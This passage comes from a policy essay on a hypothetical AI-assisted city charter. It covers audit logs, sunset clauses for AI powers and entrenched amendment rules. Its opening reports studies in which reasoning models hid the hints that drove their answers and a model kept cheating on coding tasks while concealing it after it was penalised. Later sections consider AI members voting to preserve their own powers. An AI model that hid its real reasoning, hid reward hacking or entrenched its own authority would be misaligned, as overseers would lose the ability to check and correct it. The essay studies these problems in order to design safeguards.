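Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by putting hints about the answer into questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the real reason for the answer.

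Training can make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that a model cheating on programming tasks often wrote openly about its plan. When they penalised it for writing this, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. So if the city dropped suppliers whenever an adviser's reasoning looked embarrassing, suppliers might train their models to write more acceptable reasoning without improving the advice.

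Those experiments used models from 2025, but newer models aren't necessarily easier to check. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is one company's account of one model, though OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem. A charter that relied on readable reasoning could lose its main safeguard when a supplier released an update, even if the update gave better advice. Whenever the city reviews a new version, it could test whether the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

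Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The log should record whether it holds the original or a summary, since a second model may have written the summary and left something out.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of leads, but rerunning the model is a better way to test them. The investigator could give the same version the same request 50 times with the bidder's study and 50 times without it. If the proposed crew averaged 18 with the study and 35 without it, the study had a large effect, whatever the written steps contained. She would need many runs because the same model can give different answers to the same question. She would also need the old version, which the supplier may have withdrawn years earlier, so the city should store a copy or make the supplier promise to keep one. The test can't show why the study had that effect, but the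 city may not need to know why to conclude it shouldn't have relied on a bidder's evidence.

### Who should see the record?

Immediate publication gives the most people a chance to find a mistake. An engineer in another city might have recognised the bidder's study within a day and warned the Assembly before the vote. But publishing everything has serious costs:

- Members need to explore compromises that would anger their supporters, and they may stop asking an adviser frank questions if opponents can read them the next morning.
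- The record may include residents' medical details or an operator's personnel file.
- Documents about the water system may show an attacker which valves or pumps to target.
- Lobbyists could study an adviser's instructions and past answers to learn how to influence it.

Secrecy has helped some difficult negotiations. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison's notes of its debates were not published until 1840. Madison reportedly thought the delegates would never have agreed on a constitution if they had debated in public. But secrecy also protects bad deals. A city council buying a water service has a weaker case for it than delegates founding a state.

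Delayed release would let members bargain privately while still expecting residents to judge them later. The length of the delay matters. British government records normally become public after 20 years, and on that schedule residents would see the records of the water contract only when it ended. The city could instead publish the source documents, conflicts of interest and final AI analysis a week before the vote, and the drafts and conversations two years after it. Security plans might not be safe to publish while the system is running.

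The city could seal those records and let a court open them if the operator failed or someone showed good reason to suspect misconduct. To stop one official from opening a record for political advantage, the city could split the key among the court and the two chambers, so that any two of them would have to cooperate. The public log would hold only a hash of each sealed record. The city should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could work out a short entry, such as a yes or no in a secret ballot, by hashing both possibilities and comparing the results with the log. To protect privacy, the city could also delete a resident's medical record without breaking the log, though an auditor could then see only that the record had existed.

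Sealed records may go unread until the damage is done. Independent auditors can read them earlier and publish their conclusions without the confidential details. They can check a random sample. If 2% of amendments had missing or false records, an auditor who checked 150 amendments chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such record, assuming she could recognise it. She should draw the sample after the city has published the log's root, so that nobody can fix the chosen records first.

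Residents would have to trust the auditor without seeing what she saw, so it matters who hires her. A supplier that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The Council of the EU's text of the amended AI Act lets the regulator choose instead. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent auditors, order companies to keep data and demand access to their systems. It can also recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. But the Office can use what it learns only to enforce the Act, so it couldn't investigate whether a city council had relied on a biased study.

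Illinois passed an AI audit law in 2026, but auditing an AI developer is different from auditing a legislative decision. An auditor could find no fault with a company's safety procedures without reading the record of Amendment 14. The city would probably still need its own auditor, with a fixed term and a budget that the Assembly couldn't cut after an unwelcome report.

The charter also has to settle what happens when an auditor finds a gap in the records. It could require a new vote in both chambers within 60 days. Most measures could stay in force until then, but the city would have to pause any step that it couldn't reverse, such as dismissing the 28 trained operators whom Amendment 14 had made redundant. This would be a middle course between cancelling the measure automatically, which would let opponents defeat any law by destroying its file, and doing nothing, which would give people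 with something to hide little reason to keep records.

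## When should the charter's grants of power expire, and who may amend it?

An audit may show that it was a mistake to give an AI system control of the city's water. If the grant has no end date, the 30 AI members can block its repeal. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Supporters of the AI operator would then need majorities in both chambers to keep it in control, and the Assembly could end the grant by not voting to renew it.

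### Who has to act

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in whether they continue by default. The default matters a great deal because blocking a bill is usually much easier than passing one. During a debate on a revenue law in the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the law's repeal.

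The length of a law's term affects how people behave before it expires. Gersen separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of defending or attacking it afterwards. Opponents can save their effort for the renewal if a law lasts three years, but they will treat a ten-year law much like a permanent one in its early years. A sunset clause in the city's 20-year water contract would therefore make little difference for most of the contract.

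A short term also makes a power less valuable to whoever wants it. Suppose a contract is worth v a year to a supplier, and the supplier values each year's income at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent contract is then worth v/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, a permanent contract is worth 10v and a two-year contract only 1.9v. The supplier has less reason to spend money on winning the first vote, though the prospect of renewal raises the contract's value and gives the supplier a reason to lobby every two years.

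Alexander Hamilton used the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding to argue that expiry improves debate. Legislators would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in public, and the opposition would alert voters to any abuse. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. A later legislature could repeal a plainly harmful law even if it were permanent, and lawmakers may examine a bill less carefully if they think it is temporary.

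*Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) describes a case where the lack of an expiry date probably mattered. In 2002 Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq, and in 2020 the Trump administration cited that law to justify killing an Iranian general. The Senate voted 55 to 45, and the House 227 to 186, for a resolution against using such old authorisations to attack Iran. The president vetoed it, and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. If the authorisation had been about to expire, the same majorities could have let it lapse, though some members might have voted differently if their votes would have ended it.

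Lawmakers also have to consider what replaces a temporary policy when it expires. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal as depending on the permanent policy that returns at expiry and on whether certain key lawmakers can accept that policy. On the water scale from 0 (human staff run everything) to 10 (the AI operator does), the Assembly's median is 4 and the Review Chamber's is 7. Suppose a temporary measure sets the policy at 7, and the chambers can only renew it unchanged or let it lapse. If the fallback is 0, the Assembly's median member votes to renew, because 7 is closer to 4 than 0 is. If the fallback is 3, she lets the measure lapse. Whoever writes the fallback can therefore greatly influence whether the measure is renewed.

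### Do expiry dates lead to real reviews?

The US Congress has put expiry dates on most national security laws, or parts of them, since 2001, according to Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* The first was the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks. When its expiry dates approached in 2005, the House passed a bill that made almost all the controversial powers permanent with only small amendments, according to JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006). Three powers, including one to obtain business records, kept their expiry dates, which successive Congresses extended, according to Lungren's *A Congressional Perspective on the PATRIOT Act Extenders*.

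Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, concludes that sunsets made counterterrorism policy worse. Lawmakers who worried about civil liberties accepted harsh measures because an expiry date seemed to limit the risk. But the date didn't lead to a serious re-evaluation, partly because the president dominates counterterrorism policy, so the mistakes lasted. Kysar (2011) also doubts that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Temporary benefits can also become entrenched. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, follows a subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem, then grew until it was extremely hard to repeal.

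Not every temporary law survives, however. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent.

The most recent case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Congress regularly extended the law from 2008, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. At least one renewal changed the rules. Since 2024 the law has required sign-off, written reasons and records when analysts search the data for Americans, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026).

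In 2026 the deadline again led to months of negotiation, and Congress postponed it twice. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in April the House passed a renewal of Section 702 with monthly reviews of FBI searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against considering it. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting head of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support an extension while he was the choice, which made the final vote at least as much about Pulte as about surveillance. The House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

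The lapse changed little. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a special court had approved another year of collection in March, and that the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out. By mid-July, lawmakers were in no apparent hurry to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The director of national intelligence later testified that collection had not fallen substantially. Letting collection continue prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also removed most of the pressure that an expiry date is supposed to create.

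The Patriot Act had a similar exception for investigations that began before its expiry date. According to Lawfare's *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions*, a former Senate lawyer thought the exception would let a court keep issuing orders for phone records as long as one such investigation stayed open.

Supporters of Section 702 have also looked for ways to avoid a separate debate. Senator Mark Warner said renewal in 2026 could pass only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups objected that putting it in the defence bill would deny members a separate vote on requiring warrants. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the law before his own party took control of Congress, because the next version would be "very different". The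 government missed a September deadline to release a court ruling that reportedly found problems with the FBI's searches, so many of the people debating renewal couldn't read it.

Expiry dates give lawmakers an occasion to review the AI's powers, but don't guarantee that they will review them well. The city could require a separate vote on each power and require the auditor's report to be published 60 days before the vote. It could also forbid renewals between an election and the new Assembly's first meeting.

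The chambers would need time to review each grant of power before it expires. Half of the US states passed sunset laws from 1976 onwards to make legislatures review their agencies regularly, but the laws quickly fell out of favour. Gersen reports that the reviews were expensive and their benefits uncertain. *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, the Cicero Institute think tank's summary of newer research, concludes that a sunset needs a believable threat of expiry and a legislature that can carry out meaningful reviews.

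### How long should an AI power last?

Gersen argues that temporary laws are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong. Grants of power to AI are an obvious candidate, because the system lawmakers examine may be much less capable than the one that holds the power a year later.

One way to estimate the change is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) later put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks a system completes 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*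 (June 2026) put it at roughly four months.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2³ = 8 in one year and 2⁶ = 64 in two.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time until eightfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold | 9 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 12 months |
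| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 19 months |

At the middle rate, if a system can do 16-hour tasks today, its successor next year could do 128-hour tasks, or about three weeks of human work. In two years, a successor could do 1,024-hour tasks, or about half a working year.

These numbers are rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point of this example is at the edge of what METR can measure. The trend could also slow down or speed up. A four-month doubling time would multiply the horizon by about a billion billion over the 20 years of the water contract, so nobody should extend the trend that far. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a system that gets better at those may not get better at running pumps.

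An error in the doubling time matters more than one in today's level. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which reduced recent values by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a cut of that size delays any given level by about six weeks. As the table shows, two-year growth is 13-fold if the doubling time is 196 days and 295-fold if it is 89 days.

A one-year term is a reasonable compromise between these estimates if the city wants a new decision before systems improve more than eightfold. That threshold is arbitrary, and a more cautious city could choose fourfold, which would shorten the term to eight months at the middle rate.

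Short terms require more frequent reviews, though. If the chambers can properly review ten AI powers a year and the city has granted 40, each power has to last four years on average, or members will start renewing them without reading the reports. At a four-month doubling time, four years means 4,096-fold growth. The city would do better to grant fewer powers, or to keep the one-year term for powers that could do serious harm and give longer terms to low-risk ones, such as sorting parking complaints.

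The city could give a company a 20-year contract to build and profit from a treatment plant, while requiring yearly renewal of the AI system's authority to run the plant without human approval. The company would have 20 years to recover its investment, since no company would build a plant if it might lose everything after 12 months. If the city refused to renew the AI system's authority, a fixed payment could compensate the company, but it should be small enough that the city could afford to refuse.

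### A first term as an experiment

A law can delay a rule or test it, as well as set an expiry date. *The Innovation State (2015)* recommends sunset clauses for rules that technology may soon make obsolete, and sunrise clauses, which delay a rule, for technology that isn't ready yet. It also recommends experimental regulations, which Ranchordás describes in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* as a way for legislators to test a rule for a limited time on a small scale.

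The results are useful only if the test is fair. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that poor design limits the internal validity of many experimental regulations, meaning their ability to show whether the rule caused the result. If the city gave the AI operator its newest plant and compared the results with those from its oldest, it would learn very little.

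Suppose instead that the city has eight similar water districts. It could choose four at random for the AI operator, leave the others to human staff, and decide in advance how to measure safety and cost. There are 70 ways to choose four districts out of eight, so if the operator made no difference, the chance that all four AI districts would outperform all four human ones would be only 1 in 70. Such a result would be fairly strong evidence about ordinary years, but it would provide little evidence about a rare disaster. The experiment would also keep human operators working in half of the city.

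### Fixed dates or model changes?

A fixed expiry date is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it may come at the wrong time. A supplier could replace its model a week after the renewal vote, and the new version would then run the water system for almost a year without review.

The charter could instead make the power expire when the model changes. As with updates to AI members, a rule that covered every update would discourage repairs. If only major updates counted, the supplier might split a major update into 20 minor ones.

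A charter that uses both methods would reduce these problems. The power could end after a year or 60 days after a material change, whichever comes first. A change would be material if it gave the system new tools or permissions, or if a comparison like the one suggested for AI members showed that the system's decisions had changed too much. The city should compare each version with the one the chambers approved, not with the previous one, so that 20 minor updates couldn't add up unnoticed. The supplier could install an urgent security repair at once and have it tested afterwards.

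A version that never changes doesn't become more capable, so the city could give it a longer term. But the city would still need to review it eventually, because attackers would use newer systems against it.

### When nobody can take over

A sunset clause gives the chambers leverage only if there are still human staff who can take back the water system when the grant expires. If none remain, expiry would leave the city without running water, so the fallback is no longer 0 on the water scale. Both chambers would renew almost any grant to avoid that, and the supplier could raise its price at every renewal.

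This can happen fairly quickly. Suppose the city keeps 40 trained operators when the AI system takes over, needs 20 to run the system by hand, and loses 10% each year without replacing them. The number left after t years is 40 × 0.9ᵗ, which falls below 20 in about six and a half years. If replacements need 30 months of training, the city has to start recruiting them by the end of the fourth year. If it hasn't, then by a renewal vote in year five it is too late to avoid a period with too few operators, though a member may think the city can still change its mind next year because 23 operators are on the payroll. Operators who never practise will also lose their skills before they leave, so the real deadline is earlier.

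A wind-down period would prevent a sudden failure. When the power lapsed, the AI operator would keep the water running for a limited time, under human supervision and with no new powers, while the city trained a crew. Section 702 shows that if a wind-down lets operations continue too comfortably, expiry has no effect and the chambers stop worrying about it. But the city will have to extend the wind-down if it is shorter than the training.

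The better protection is to make the AI operator's authority depend on the city having people who could replace it. The rule could require at least 25 trained operators who had run each plant by hand within the past year. If the number fell below 25, the city would have to start training immediately, and the chambers couldn't renew the AI's authority until the crew was back to 25. The city would pay every year for a crew that might never have to take over, and members would be tempted to cut it, as they did with Amendment 14. An ordinary vote therefore shouldn't be enough to change the staffing rule.

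### Who should be able to amend the charter?

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a constitution for the AI systems that will increasingly run buildings and cities. It treats entrenchment as something to design, which means deciding which rules belong at which level and how hard each level should be to amend. People choose these rules without knowing the future, so some should be easy to revise and others hard.

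The city could have three levels of rules. Ordinary measures would set water prices and renew existing AI powers. Charter rules would cover committees, deadlines and the routine work of the chambers, and would need a larger majority. A protected core would contain the human-only Assembly, the survival veto, the expiry of AI powers, the minimum number of trained operators, and the procedure for amendment.

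In this city, requiring a two-thirds majority in both chambers to change the core would make it easier for the AI members to protect their own powers, even though the rule is an obvious way to protect the charter from AI systems. Blocking a measure in the Review Chamber would take only 21 of them instead of all 30, because the other 39 members would be one vote short of the 40 needed.

| Who must approve an amendment | Votes needed | What AI votes can do | Main weakness |
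|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of both chambers | 67 of 100 and 40 of 60 | Any 21 AI members can block it; all 30 need only 10 humans to carry the Review Chamber | AI members vote on their own powers |
| Two-thirds of the humans in both chambers | 67 of 100 and 20 of 30 | Nothing directly | Politicians may share an interest that residents don't |
| A referendum | A majority of those voting | Nothing directly | Slow, and AI systems may influence the voters |

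If only humans can amend the charter, AI systems cannot vote on amendments, but they can still influence the members who do, since members may rely on AI advisers to explain the amendment. A referendum brings in people who have no seats to protect. However, AI systems can talk to every resident separately, and most voters have less time than a legislator to study a technical clause.

Referendums can make rules very hard to change. Australia requires a national majority and majorities in at least four of its six states to amend its constitution, and voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposals. A sensible rule for the city's protected core would require approval by two-thirds of the human members, then a referendum several months later. The same process would be excessive for changing committee deadlines.

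### Easy to narrow, hard to widen

The charter could also make it harder to give AI systems power than to take it away, because the city can later add to a grant that is too small but may be unable to reverse one that is too large. A measure that gave AI systems more power would have to go through the full procedure for the core, while 51 votes in the Assembly could take power away.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a temporary majority wrongly withdraws a useful AI power, such as detecting contamination automatically, and that restoring it takes three years on average. The power would then last about ten years on average before each three-year gap, so the city would have it only 77% of the time. Residents could become ill during the gaps. The city could shorten the gaps by letting a simple majority of the human members in both chambers restore a withdrawn power on its old terms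 within a year.

Somebody also has to decide which changes widen AI power, and the charter should define a widening by its effect. A bill to save money by dismissing the human supervisors could widen AI power without mentioning AI. Cutting the Review Chamber's human seats from 30 to 20 wouldn't change the AI members' powers, but it would give them 60% of the votes. The definition could cover any measure that lets an AI system do more without human approval, increases the AI share of votes, or makes it harder for humans to take over. If a bill both widened and narrowed AI power, the stricter procedure would apply unless its supporters split it into separate bills.

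Renewing an AI power on identical terms could require only an ordinary majority in each chamber, with the AI members abstaining. They have to abstain because otherwise they could renew an AI power in the Review Chamber with the help of a single human. Any change in the terms would count as new power, which would prevent a power from growing a little at each renewal. If renewals on identical terms also counted as a widening of power, each AI power would need a referendum every year.

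The asymmetry becomes much harder to defend if some AI systems turn out to be persons. A simple majority should be able to take away an AI system's control of the pumps, but perhaps not its right to a hearing or to a saved copy of itself. The simple-majority rule should apply only to power over other people and the services they need. Changing any protections that AI systems have should require the ordinary amendment procedure.

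### Changing the lock before opening the door

Suppose Article 12 of the city's charter requires a two-thirds vote of the human members and a referendum to widen AI power. Article 40, on amendments, lets simple majorities in both chambers change any article, unless that article sets a stricter rule for its own amendment. Article 12's stricter rule covers grants of power but doesn't mention changes to its own text.

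The supplier's allies could first use Article 40 to delete the strict procedure from Article 12. The AI members could supply all but one of the votes needed in the Review Chamber. The allies could then use the same votes to give the AI operator permanent control. Both steps would follow the charter's text but together defeat its purpose.

Real constitutions have this weakness too. Under Article V of the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the article doesn't clearly protect that rule from amendment. Some legal scholars have suggested the country could first amend Article V to remove the rule and then change the Senate. Judges might reject the manoeuvre, as with the British Parliament Acts, but it would be better not to depend on them.

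The answer is to entrench both the protected clause and the rule for amending it. Article 40 could say:

*Any change to Article 12, to this article, or to the meaning of a term used in either, requires the procedure in Article 12 as it stood before the change.*

The first step would then be as hard as the second. The clause covers definitions because a simple majority could otherwise redefine "AI system" to exclude the water operator. It should also cover any replacement of the whole charter and any change to how the city appoints the judges who interpret it.

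Ghoroghi proposes a digital twin, a computer model of the physical system, that would stand between decisions and equipment and stop any command that broke a higher rule. In the city, the twin could block commands that relied on an expired power, so that the power ended in practice as well as in law. But an engineer who changed the twin's code could restore the power without anyone amending the charter. Ghoroghi accepts that such a verifier can be wrong and needs governing. Any change to the code that enforces Article 12 should therefore need approval from the court's engineers and an entry in the public log.

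No text can protect itself from people who decide to ignore it, but entrenching both articles does force them to break the rules openly.

### A promise its author could rewrite

Without entrenchment, the body that makes a commitment can later drop it. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

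Anthropic could do this in one step because it wrote the policy and could replace it without the agreement of a court, regulator or second chamber. The change was public, so outsiders could criticise it, but they couldn't stop it.

The new policy may still be the better one. If one company pauses while less careful rivals continue, the pause may achieve little or even do harm, and a company that discovers this should be able to change its policy. But competition also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to drop the pledge, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more. If the amendment procedure involves someone else, the author has to persuade people who don't share its commercial interests, even if its motives remain unclear.

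This is one voluntary policy at one company, so it is weak evidence of how legislatures behave. It is more relevant to the city's dealings with suppliers. If a supplier promises to keep old versions of its model or share its test results, the city should put the promise in a contract that neither side can change alone.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, makes a similar objection to the separate documents, also called constitutions, that companies use to train their models. When a company writes one alone, it makes political choices for the public and asks the public to trust it. Abiri wants citizens to help write a constitution that developers would have to use in training every leading model in a country. If the city's AI members got their standing instructions from such a document, a supplier couldn't legally rewrite them alone.

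### Does entrenchment preserve mistakes?

People who entrench a rule assume they know better than the people who will later want to change it, and they are sometimes badly wrong. Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the importation of enslaved people. Entrenchment can also protect a flawed veto from reform, as with Northern Ireland's petition of concern.

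This objection is especially serious for a charter about AI, because the people who write it will know less about the technology than later readers. If they expected AI to improve slowly and fixed the number of AI seats, or the five years that the survival veto allows for regaining control, the city could be left with a number that no longer made sense.

One option is to make only part of the charter hard to amend. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the written principles used to train a national AI model, with Denmark as its example. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while citizens and a deliberative body would regularly revise the rest. The paper argues that a constitution stops constraining anyone if it changes too easily and stops representing its society if it is too rigid.

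They also propose a way to record disagreement, in which each provision would be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until someone has to apply it. A contested provision contains the main text and one or more minority versions, along with who supported each and why. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed debate, is shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concerns values more than facts. This keeps a minority version ready in case opinion changes, and lets readers see that the process may be flawed if the same group is always in the minority.

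The city could use this for the question of how much risk residents should accept in return for lower bills. It wouldn't suit the question of how long operators take to train, because evidence could settle that. A charter also has to be applied in the meantime, so it would need to specify that the main text, not the minority version, is binding.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the revision process in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens were malicious, provided that three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. A company that wanted to capture the process would therefore target the deliberative body, and the simulation doesn't show how to maintain that share of good-faith members. The paper also leaves open who should write the first version and who has the authority to put changes into effect.

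The protected core of the city's charter should consist mostly of principles, such as the rule that humans must always be able to take back control of the water system. The numbers that put a principle into practice should be easier to revise, at least in the cautious direction. A simple majority could raise the minimum crew from 25 to 35, but lowering it to 15 would need the full procedure. If the original number was too high, the city would waste money until enough people agreed to lower it.

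The charter could also set an expiry date for entrenchment, as Article V did for its protection of the slave trade. That would limit how long a mistake could last, but it would give opponents of a good safeguard a date to wait for. A scheduled review is safer. Every five years, a panel of residents chosen by lot could examine the protected core and send any change it proposed to a referendum without the chambers' consent. If the panel did nothing, the safeguards would stay in force. Every AI power would still end on its own date unless humans voted to keep it.
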